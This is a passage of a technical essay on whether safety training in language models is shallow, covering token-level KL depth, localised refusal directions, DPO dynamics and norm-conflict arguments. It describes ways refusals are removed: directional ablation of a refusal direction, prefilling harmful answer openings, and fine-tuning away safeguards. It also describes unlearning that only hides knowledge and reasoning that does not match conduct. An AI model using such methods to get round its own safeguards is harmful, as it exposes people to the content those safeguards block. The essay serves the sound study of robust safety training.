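# Is safety training in language models shallow? Where safety behaviour sits in the network and how easily it is removed

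## What "shallow", "localised" and "removable" mean for a trained safety behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. The companies that build these models also train them to avoid harm, so a chat model will usually refuse to explain how to break into a house and will tend to choose the less harmful option in a dilemma. Both are safety behaviours. Researchers have studied refusal most, probably because refusals are easy to count.

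Trained safety behaviours often turn out to be fragile. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traced several known weaknesses to one cause, which it named "shallow safety alignment". People now use "shallow" for quite different kinds of claims. A related, broader hypothesis is that training on people's preferences leaves safety behaviour in a thin part of the network, where it is easy to remove, while behaviour that comes from weighing reasons spreads through the network and is harder to remove. Whether this is right depends on what "thin", "spread" and "remove" mean, and defining them requires some knowledge of the parts of a language model.

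### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many experiments on refusal, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The model uses the vector that leaves the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

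Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total at each token's position is the residual stream, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a shared channel between components in different layers. Two kinds of component add to it, attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). An attention head brings in information from elsewhere in the text. It gives each position up to the current one a weight, gathers information according to those weights and adds the result to the current position's stream (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). An MLP works on one position at a time. In symbols, a layer first updates the vector h to h + (the sum of its heads' outputs), and then updates the new h to h + MLP(h).

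An MLP consists of neurons, 14,336 of them in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Since everything in the stream is a sum of vectors, researchers often talk about directions in it. A direction is a fixed pattern across the stream's 4,096 numbers. A single number, which varies with the input, measures how much of the stream lies along that direction.

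A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and once training ends they stay the same for every request. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers it computes afresh each time. Someone can try to remove a behaviour by changing the weights, through further training or direct editing, or can leave the weights alone and alter the activations while the model runs. We can therefore ask where a behaviour sits in the weights or where it sits in the activations, and the answers may differ.

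### The order of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model is not much use as an assistant. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) notes that the original GPT-3 often responded to plain factual questions by repeating them or producing variations on them, and that base models show no particular disposition to refuse risky requests. After pretraining, developers apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, and then preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

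There are several ways to do preference optimisation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs, without a reward model, and uses a copy of the model from before this stage as a reference. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) needs neither a reward model nor a reference model. It trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and adds a penalty that grows as the odds of the rejected answer rise relative to those of the preferred one. RLHF is fiddly, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), and DPO has become a standard alternative for models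 with public weights.

RLHF normally starts from a model that has already gone through SFT (*One Goal, Many Challenges*, 2025), and Qi and colleagues describe safety training as typically a mixture of the two. If a released chat model has fragile refusals, the fault may therefore lie with RLHF, with SFT or with the examples used in both.

Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning is SFT in which the example answers give written reasons before they reach a safety decision. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) classifies this method, plain SFT and ORPO by whether they use preferences and whether they use reasoning. The study includes no method that uses both. ORPO uses only preferences and reasoning-augmented fine-tuning uses only reasoning, so comparing them directly changes two things at once, and each has to be compared with plain SFT, which uses neither.

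### Two claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a safety behaviour produced by preference optimisation depends on a small part of the network and a small intervention removes it, while a safety behaviour shaped by evaluative reasoning depends on many parts and takes more to remove. Most of the published evidence concerns preference-trained models. It cannot establish the claim about reasoning, because behaviour trained through reasons might be just as fragile. Both claims also link where a behaviour is located to how easily it is removed, but evidence about one does not establish the other.

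"Evaluative reasoning" needs a strict definition here. It means weighing reasons for and against an action so that the result decides what the model does. Text that looks like weighing is not enough. Millière examined DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and found cases in which the written reasoning raised a safety concern and the answer contained the harmful material anyway. For Millière, real deliberation about norms would involve at least:

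- reliable detection of conflicts between norms, in unfamiliar settings too;
- an accurate assessment of how relevant and how strong each norm is in the case at hand;
- a principled resolution that weighs the competing considerations;
- conduct that agrees with the outcome.

In the R1 cases, the model's reasoning and conduct do not agree. The cases come from one early-generation model, so they do not show that later reasoning models fail in the same way. But they do show why training a model on written reasons, which an experiment can easily do, is different from giving it evaluative reasoning, which is what the hypothesis is about.

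### Four senses of "shallow"

Qi and colleagues define "shallow" in terms of a model's output, not its layers or neurons. They call a model's alignment shallow if training has changed the base model's word probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal. To measure this depth, they compare the trained model with the base model at each token position and see how far into the answer their probabilities still differ. In the Llama and Gemma models they tested, the differences were mostly at the start. They call alignment deep if the model can recover after an answer has begun badly.

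Other researchers mean that the behaviour is "localised", or dependent on few parts of the network. That term is vague unless they name the kind of part. In their review, Nguyen and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and Chen and colleagues, who found that as few as 5% of neurons account for more than 90% of the causal effect. These are still sizeable groups in a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, where 50 heads would be about one in twenty of the total and 5% of the MLP neurons would be roughly 23,000.

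"Shallow" can also describe a small change in the weights. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues for the view that safety fine-tuning fails because it only minimally changes MLP weights. "Minimally" could mean that the weights moved a short distance or that few of them moved. Changing every weight in the network slightly can move the weights a shorter total distance than making a large change to one matrix in one layer, even though it changes more of them.

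Millière uses "shallow" mainly in a philosophical sense. On this account, preference tuning reinforces dispositions to respond in certain ways to certain prompts, but gives the model no means of deliberating when norms conflict. If a request has a respectable purpose but dangerous content, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and the model follows whichever disposition the wording activates more strongly. Millière compares this with people who follow moral rules of thumb and go wrong in unusual cases. The essay also treats the token finding and the small size of the change made by fine-tuning as evidence of shallowness, but gives more importance to the missing deliberation. The cumulative case is reasonable, but it combines different kinds of evidence. Measuring tokens or weights does not show how a model will behave when it faces conflicts that its training did not cover.

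Any of these properties can hold without the others. A single layer could add the same vector at every position, shifting the word probabilities throughout the answer. The behaviour would then be localised in one layer but deep in tokens. Or a network could use all its layers to match requests against a memorised list of forbidden topics, without representing why those topics are forbidden. Counting refusals would not reveal either arrangement. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that two models with identical outputs may produce them through radically different computations.

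### Why "removable" is a separate property

How removable a behaviour is depends on how many training steps, how many examples or how large an edit it takes to make the behaviour disappear. It also depends on the kind of intervention available. Removing the same behaviour may take very different amounts of effort for a person who can only type prompts, a customer who can fine-tune the model through a company's service and a researcher who holds the weights.

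Qi and colleagues themselves provide a case in which few tokens did not mean easy removal. They designed a fine-tuning objective that restrains changes to the probabilities of the first tokens, and safety behaviour then held up better under further training. The objective guards the opening of the answer. It does nothing to extend the behaviour further in, so removal became harder while token depth stayed roughly where it was. (The protection does depend on whoever runs the fine-tuning choosing to use that objective.)

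The place where a behaviour is located may not be the easiest place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. The study located each fact by causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a sentence with random noise, restores the internal state at one place from a clean run, and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. It then edited the MLP weights at various layers to make the model produce a false answer. Edits generally worked no better in the layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success,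 and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the task, including one that erased the fact and one designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. In the closest variant, tracing results were related to editing success, but ignoring them and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better. These results concern facts in one fairly small model, and a safety behaviour may differ. Still, they show that we can't assume that locating a behaviour tells us where to edit the network to remove it.

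A safety behaviour that depends on small changes to the weights can still be hard to remove. Someone with the base model can subtract the difference, but anyone else has to find the change first, and later training on unrelated material may never disturb it. Human psychology suggests that dispositions without reasons can also be hard to change. Millière mentions moral dumbfounding, in which people hold to a moral judgement although they cannot give a reason for it. Conduct that follows from weighing reasons might even be easier to change in one respect, since a false but persuasive claim could alter the verdict without any change to the network.

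A safety behaviour that has stopped appearing may not have been removed. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to lose hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than erase it. Similarly, refusals may drop to zero while most of the mechanism that produced them remains, in which case a little training could bring them back. Ease of removal also has some merit. Nguyen and colleagues list the ability to correct safety behaviour through small, targeted edits as a property developers should want, separate from the property of not depending on a few fragile components.

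### Distributed codes and distributed mechanisms

"Distributed" is the usual opposite of "localised", and it also has two meanings. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity across many neurons represents a concept, with no single neuron standing for it. Barez and colleagues trace this idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. In a distributed mechanism, many parts each help produce a behaviour. For example, a direction in the residual stream is a distributed code if its pattern runs across all 4,096 numbers, but it is still a single object that a researcher can delete in one operation.

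Work published in 2026 challenged the view, standard for several years, that codes in language models are tangled as well as distributed. A single neuron had seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, superposition, was that unrelated concepts share neurons when a network has more concepts than neurons. Researchers therefore trained second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the open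 model Qwen3-32B have one main job, while about another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says that the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one thing.

The following month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the name John in both cases, even though the inputs seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

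Their result on facts shows the difference between a code and a mechanism. Making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, so the mechanism was distributed. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the code could be read one neuron at a time.

Not everyone accepts that networks are clean in general. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, holds that the residual stream packs in more concepts than it has dimensions, but that the MLP neurons do not. The number of neurons at work is also in dispute. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter for any one token. Its sparsity figures come from a single model. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already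 clean, part 1*, applied a similar test to 23 models. To keep its predictions almost unchanged, the largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one (21.5% against 37.9%), but far more neurons per token (about 286,000 against 14,000).

The dispute over neurons is mainly about how they encode information, whereas the hypothesis is about the mechanisms that produce safety behaviour. If Cammarata is right, researchers should find it easier to tell what each neuron contributes to a refusal, but that would not settle how many neurons a refusal needs or how many someone would have to alter to stop it.

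### A four-layer example

A toy model illustrates the difference between "distributed" and "hard to remove". Suppose each of a network's four layers adds one unit to the residual stream along the same direction, r, when a request is harmful, and nothing along r when it is harmless. The network refuses if the final stream has at least two units along r.

| Intervention on a harmful request | Units left along r | Result |
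|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Refuses |
| Delete any one layer's contribution | 3 | Refuses |
| Delete any two | 2 | Refuses |
| Delete any three | 1 | Answers |
| Delete direction r after every layer | 0 | Answers |

The last row is directional ablation. If r has length one, the operation replaces the stream h with h − (h·r)r, where h·r is the amount of h that lies along r. In the example, the refusal mechanism is spread evenly over every layer, and an edit in one dimension removes it. Real chat models resemble the example in at least one respect, since Nguyen and colleagues credit Arditi and colleagues with finding that refusal follows a single direction.

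A researcher who deleted the layers one at a time would find that no single layer is needed, although the four together are. Activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another, can mislead in the same way. Copying one layer's contribution from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one adds only one unit, which is too little to reach the threshold.

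The threshold also affects how hard refusal is to remove, even if the layout stays the same. If refusal needed all four units, deleting any one layer would end it. If it needed only one, it would survive the loss of three layers, but removing r would still end it.

To withstand an edit that deletes one direction, the network needs a second direction that can trigger refusal, and adding layers does not help. Suppose requests about weapons produce four units along one direction, requests about fraud produce four along another at right angles to it, and two units along either are enough for a refusal. Deleting the weapons direction does not affect refusals about fraud. Deleting the direction halfway between the two leaves each kind of request with two units along its own direction, which is still enough. Whichever single direction one deletes, the units left for the two kinds of request add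 up to at least four, so at least one kind keeps two or more and is still refused.

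## Why preference training might leave only a thin layer

One can argue for a thin layer from the way training works, before looking inside any model. The argument has five premises:

1. Training settles on whatever change lowers the loss most cheaply. (The loss is the number that training tries to reduce.)
2. For harmful requests, the cheap change is to recognise the topic and start a refusal.
3. A shortcut of this kind involves few parts of the network.
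4. A behaviour that depends on few parts is easy to remove.
5. Learning to weigh reasons requires changes to many more parts.

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 supports fairly well the claims that a model can learn to refuse with only small changes, though much of that work also applies to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The claims about which parts of the network change are less well supported.

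### How the DPO loss fades

With DPO, one can calculate how much a pair of answers still has to teach the model. Each pair consists of a preferred answer, y_w, and a rejected answer, y_l, to the same request x. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for one pair as

loss = −log σ(β × Δ), where

Δ = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

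Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a whole answer, and π_ref is the probability that the reference copy assigns to it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to the copy. Δ measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. It starts at 0 because the two models are identical at first.

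Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the size of the update is proportional to σ(−β × Δ). At β = 0.1, the study's default, this weight is 0.5 when Δ is 0, about 0.12 when Δ is 20 and under 0.01 when Δ is 50. Learning from a pair therefore nearly stops once the model has separated the two answers, whether or not it has learned anything about why one was better. This slowdown is deliberate. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate into repeating a single word.

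The opening of an answer can supply most of the separation. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token contributes to Δ. Suppose the reference copy opens with a refusal 1% of the time and with "Sure" half the time, and training changes these figures to 99% and one in a million. The refusal's log-probability rises by about 4.6 and the other answer's falls by about 13.1, so Δ is 17.7 and the weight has fallen to about 0.15, although nothing after the opening has changed.

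But the loss depends only on the total. If both answers are 200 tokens long, making every token of the preferred answer 4.5% more likely and every token of the rejected one 4.5% less likely also gives a Δ of about 18. The loss also doesn't determine whether each answer's probability rises or falls. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* points out that the probability of an unsafe rejected answer can rise while the margin grows, provided the preferred answer's probability rises faster. So training can reduce the loss by changing mainly the opening tokens, but the formula doesn't explain why it would.

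### Why the opening might take most of the change

Im and Li analysed DPO mathematically in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* and found that a model learns a preference between two kinds of behaviour faster when its internal vectors for them are easier to tell apart. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that training takes the easiest route. However, the analysis trains only the last layer, so it can't show which layers a full training run would use.

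In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer because the rest is predictable. Once an answer has begun with an apology and "I cannot", even a base model can continue the refusal. If the model already gives the next token a probability close to 1, a small change in the weights barely alters that probability, so the training signal at that position is weak. They show that if every token after a certain point has a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the probabilities there is below C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the network's raw scores. They use this bound to prove that gradient descent, in both SFT and DPO, leaves the model's predictions at later positions close to the base model's.

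Real models meet the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The averages rose sharply after the first few tokens, but Lyu and colleagues count values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language, and at ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which rules nothing out. They acknowledge that their evidence supports a softer version of the assumption. The theorem also requires a learning rate low enough to keep the total change in the weights small, which assumes part of the conclusion. The mechanism is plausible, but the proof does not establish how strong it is in practice.

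Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses a model trained to minimise expected harm plus a penalty for departing from the base model. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens. Young proves that the training signal about harm at position t equals the covariance between h_t and the direction of weight change that would make the chosen token more likely. This signal is zero if the choice of token doesn't affect the answer's expected harm.

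If every answer that begins with an apology is harmless and every answer that begins with "Sure" is harmful, the first token fully determines whether the answer is harmful, and later positions get no training signal about harm. Neither longer training nor more data of the same kind would change this. Young proposes changing the objective by adding a penalty, at every position, for failing to recover from a harmful beginning.

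The opening of a response usually makes harm likely but doesn't settle it. For those cases, Young proves a weaker result, that the signal at a position is limited by the square root of the variance in harm that the position resolves. Late tokens that still affect harm slightly can therefore get a small signal. The analysis also considers one request at a time and assumes harm is known, whereas in practice a reward model estimates it and may be wrong.

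A third account appeals to the order in which the model writes. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence every later prediction. They say this holds for SFT, RLHF and DPO alike, but they describe the mechanism without deriving how large it is. Their own data complicate the picture of a bare refusal phrase. The tokens that a base model favoured more than a chat model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, which suggests that training also shifts style. (They compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change of release.)

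The preference signal in the training examples may also be concentrated early in each answer. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), models trained by DPO on only the first 40–50% of each answer's tokens did as well as or better than models trained on full answers. Answers written by people gave the same pattern, so it is probably not just a product of how language models write. However, half an answer is still far more than a few tokens, and the study offers no theory of why the signal comes early.

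None of these explanations is specific to preference optimisation. The accounts by Lyu and colleagues and Bach and colleagues explicitly cover SFT, so if their reasoning is right, imitating short refusals should also produce a shallow change. The form of the answers may matter more than the type of loss. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment of a request before committing to a decision. Its probabilities differed from the untrained model's throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and the difference then faded. Young's analysis would predict roughly this pattern if the decision came later in the answer. Moving the decision later can therefore increase token depth, even if the model decides in the same way as before.

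### Does a cheap change involve few parts?

Preference training probably has to change little in a model to make it refuse, because the model can already write refusals. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. On this view, safety training makes refusals more likely but leaves the model able to produce harmful text. The evidence comes from other researchers' work on reasoning tasks, so applying it to safety is an inference. Still, it fits the observation that a base model can continue a refusal someone else has started. Training might then only need to make the model start a refusal when it recognises a harmful topic.

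Even so, a change that affects only a few tokens could depend on many parts of the network. A transformer uses all its layers to compute the probability of the first token, so a change to that token alone could involve every layer.

The usual objection to the thin-layer view is that preference training updates all the weights, unless developers choose to train only a small set of added ones. Gradient descent also has no built-in tendency to concentrate a change. Suppose 100 weights have equal influence on a refusal score and training has to raise the score by one unit. Changing one weight by 1 would do it, and so would changing each of them by 0.01. The weights move a Euclidean distance of 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Gradient descent makes the second change, which is both the smallest that works and the most widely spread.

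The objection does not prove that safety behaviour is distributed, because many of the updates may do nothing for safety. Young notes in an appendix that a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training that acts on the opening of an answer also changes the probabilities further on. But once the harmfulness of the answer is settled, these later changes are uncorrelated with harm. This result concerns positions in the text rather than layers or neurons, but a weight can similarly change without safety behaviour coming to depend on it.

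Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out which changes matter. *Alignment may be localized* notes that relatively little work has done this with preference-tuned models. Until someone has tested a given model this way, the premise that only a few parts matter is a guess.

The premise that behaviour is easy to remove if it depends on only a few parts of the network is also weak. For the facts that Hase and colleagues edited, where a fact seemed to be stored was a poor guide to where an edit would work. And if a small part has several functions, deleting it removes the refusal but damages something else.

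### Millière's argument about conflicting norms

The last premise is about reasons. Millière makes the fullest case for treating reasons as different in kind, and his argument depends on how people handle conflicts between norms. He uses a distinction, which goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross, between prima facie duties and what one ought to do all things considered. A prima facie duty counts in favour of an action but can be outweighed, and what one ought to do all things considered depends on weighing such duties against each other. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend and comes across a serious accident has a duty to keep the promise, but a stronger duty to help.

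Fraudsters exploit conflicts like this. For example, a caller claims to be a colleague who has lost access to important files just before a deadline. The employee who answers has a duty to help colleagues and a duty to protect information, and the caller's urgency makes helping feel more pressing. An employee who stops to think can consider what would happen if they refused, or whether there is a safer way to help. Millière holds that this ability to override a first reaction makes people much harder to manipulate than language models, especially when the stakes are high and people have time to think.

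He argues that the dispositions reinforced by preference training are no substitute because they generalise only locally. A model that has learned to refuse a request about bombs will probably refuse one about missiles, but it may fail when a request makes norms conflict in an unfamiliar way. Developers can train against each new trick, but always after someone has found it.

Millière argues that reasoning models are no exception, even though they write out intermediate steps. Besides the mismatch between reasoning and conduct in DeepSeek R1, he cites tests of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It resisted the most effective attacks in one benchmark better than the company's standard model, GPT-4o, but still failed against 28% of them. In a public contest, attacks succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o. He concludes that training on mathematics and code, which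 had improved these models' general reasoning, doesn't automatically produce reliable reasoning about norms.

He is more hopeful about deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. The first stage is SFT on reasoning that refers to the policies. In the second, another model, given the policies, grades the results, and reinforcement learning rewards the better ones. In o1, the method reduced both harmful answers and refusals of legitimate requests. This supports his view, because a model that had only become more inclined to refuse would normally refuse more legitimate requests too. But o1 is also the model that failed in the tests above.

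Millière considers the objection that people also fall for manipulation, even though they can deliberate. He replies that they mostly do so when they are hurried, overloaded or unaware of the conflict, and that AI systems do not face the same constraints. I think the reply is reasonable as a defence of deliberation, but it weakens his diagnosis, because if people can have the capacity to deliberate and still fail, a model's failure does not show that it lacks that capacity. The model may be able to weigh the norms but not do so, or may weigh them without any effect on its answer. People also have protections other than deliberation, such as calling a colleague back to confirm their identity. A study that exposed people and models to the same manipulation, with and without such protections, would be a better test than the comparison he draws from psychology.

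Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that developers should align AI systems with norms suited to the systems' social roles and agreed on by the people affected, instead of with anyone's preferences. This would change the target of training, but it would not by itself supply the capacity that Millière finds missing, since a model could learn the norms of an assistant's role as another set of dispositions.

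We can also infer little from Millière's argument about where safety behaviour sits in the network. A disposition that goes wrong in unfamiliar cases could still involve every layer. If he is right, behaviour shaped by reasons should generalise better, but we would need a separate argument to show that it is more widely distributed across the network.

### What if the capacity is already there?

The opposing view is that models already understand moral reasons and need only act on them. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, which is not a direct reply to Millière, the philosopher Seth Lazar judges that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He thinks they clearly gain some deep moral understanding from pretraining, by learning to predict text. He distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence,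 which is being disposed to act on them.

If Lazar is right about pretraining, the premise that learning reasons requires changes across much of the network is doubtful. Safety training would have to connect the model's existing capacity to understand reasons to its decisions, and that connection could be small. The resulting behaviour would depend on reasons, and perhaps on much of the network, even though training had added only a thin layer. Someone might then remove the behaviour by cutting the connection, and the model would understand the reasons as well as before but no longer act on them.

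His evidence is strongest for analytical competence, which he says his group has mostly studied. He makes much of his case by inviting readers to give a good model hard moral problems and compare its answers with most people's. He also reports a finding that fits Millière's picture better than his own. According to work by his group, training models to obey their own rules also makes them insist that users comply with rules, even absurd or unjust ones. A model that weighed the reasons behind a rule should not do this.

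Tests of moral consistency give mixed results. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) kept the content of moral scenarios constant and changed only the framing of the prompt. Models contradicted themselves at rates from almost zero to 78%. Instability is therefore not inevitable, but the high rates are evidence against a stable capacity for moral reasoning in some of the conditions tested. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared reasoning and default versions of models, using 14 models and 27 dilemmas. Reasoning made the models' justifications more coherent, but it could also move their choices further from people's. This divergence may be an error or a considered disagreement, and we can't tell which by measuring agreement with public opinion.

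According to *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026), existing evaluations mostly test whether a model's outputs reflect human values and barely test how it applies principles to particular cases. Millière's and Lazar's claims are both mainly about how models apply principles, so high scores on the existing tests would not show which claim is right.

### Written reasons can be a shortcut too

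Even a model trained on answers that give reasons may learn only the form of the reasoning. SFT on reasoned answers uses the same next-token prediction loss as SFT on bare refusals. If every example mentions possible harm, cites policy and then refuses, the model can learn to recognise the topic, choose the verdict and write reasoning to match. The reasoning would then appear before the verdict without affecting it. The mechanism Lyu and colleagues describe would also apply, because stock reasoning is easy to predict once it has begun. Disabling the attention heads involved in the reasoning is one way to check whether the verdict depends on it.

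The choice of training examples can make this shortcut less effective. Suppose a parent asks about a poison because a child has just swallowed it. A model that goes by topic will refuse, while one that weighs the reasons will help. If the training data contain many pairs of requests on the same topic where the reasons favour helping with one and refusing the other, recognising the topic no longer produces a low loss, and the model has to use more of the information in the request. Developers can do the same in preference optimisation by building preference pairs in which the better answer to a dangerous-sounding request is sometimes a refusal and sometimes help. The easy route in the second premise would then stop working, even if the data contained no written reasons.

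## How far into an answer safety training reaches

Several of the explanations above predict that safety training will mainly change the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues had already measured this on harmful requests when they coined the term "shallow safety alignment" in 2024. They credit Lin and colleagues with finding the same pattern outside safety, where the differences between chat models and their base models fade as a text gets longer.

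### Comparing two models token by token

To compare a chat model with its base model at one position in an answer, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a request x and an answer y, the divergence at position k is

D_k = Σ p_aligned(v | x, y_<k) × log [p_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / p_base(v | x, y_<k)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and y_<k is the part of the answer before position k. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the chat model gives them 99% and 1% and the base model gives them 1% and 99%, the divergence is about 4.5. If the chat model gives them 60% and 40% and the base model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.02.

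The result depends on which answers the models score. Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests, obtained harmful answers to them from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards, and ran Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and their chat versions over these answers. At position 30, each model has 29 tokens of a harmful answer behind it, so a high divergence means that the chat model would still continue differently from its base model. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the chat models predicted the next token much as the base models did. Changing only the opening can still make a harmful answer very unlikely in normal use, as in the earlier DPO example.

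The calculation uses only the two models' outputs, so the curve shows where in the answer the output probabilities changed but can't show which parts of the network changed, or how many.

### Starting a model on the wrong answer

If safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin, a base model should behave much like a chat model when its answer is started with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this with five stock refusal openings. The chat models opened with such a phrase more than 96% of the time. Without a supplied opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With one, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best for both, while "I apologize" alone left about 14% of answers harmful.

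When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model went on to answer harmfully 42.1% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time. GPT-4 graded the answers, and only its worst grade counted as harmful, so not all of the remaining 43% were fully safe. Still, the rate rose little after the first ten tokens, which suggests that the chat model kept some resistance later in the answer.

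Qi and colleagues attribute the weakness to the answers used in training. People who write example answers for SFT don't start an answer with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. RLHF assigns rewards to the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

To supply the missing examples, they fine-tuned the Llama chat model further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the training target was an ordinary refusal, and half the time it was up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer followed abruptly by a refusal. The rest of the training data was ordinary requests with the model's original answers, which kept its other behaviour stable. After this training, the model diverged much more from the base model at later positions. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were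 supplied, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also resisted attacks that don't tamper with the answer better than before. On the same 330 requests, the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. General usefulness declined slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

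This remedy uses SFT, but preference optimisation can also reach further into an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DPO to train three models of 8 to 9 billion weights, starting from versions whose refusals others had removed. They trained one group of models on preference pairs in random order and the other in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. Each stage began with a fresh reference copy, which restores the training signal that DPO loses as it separates preferred answers from rejected ones. At positions 20 to 100 of an unsafe answer, the log-probability of each token fell by an average of 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with staged training. In natural logarithms, these drops mean the tokens became about 27 and 8,000 times less likely, respectively.

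Even ordinary DPO had therefore changed probabilities well beyond the opening. This is less surprising because DPO explicitly lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer. The change did not guarantee recovery, however. When started on a harmful answer, the ordinary DPO models continued harmfully in 34% to 60% of cases, against 15% to 29% after staged training. A model can become less likely to produce one harmful wording and produce another instead. Still, the threefold difference between two versions of DPO is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference optimisation inherently produces a fixed, shallow change.

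### A signal of harm deep in the answer

A chat model that continues a harmful answer may no longer recognise the harm, or it may still represent the harm internally without acting on it. Output probabilities cannot distinguish these cases. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal representations and found strong evidence that the models still represent the harm.

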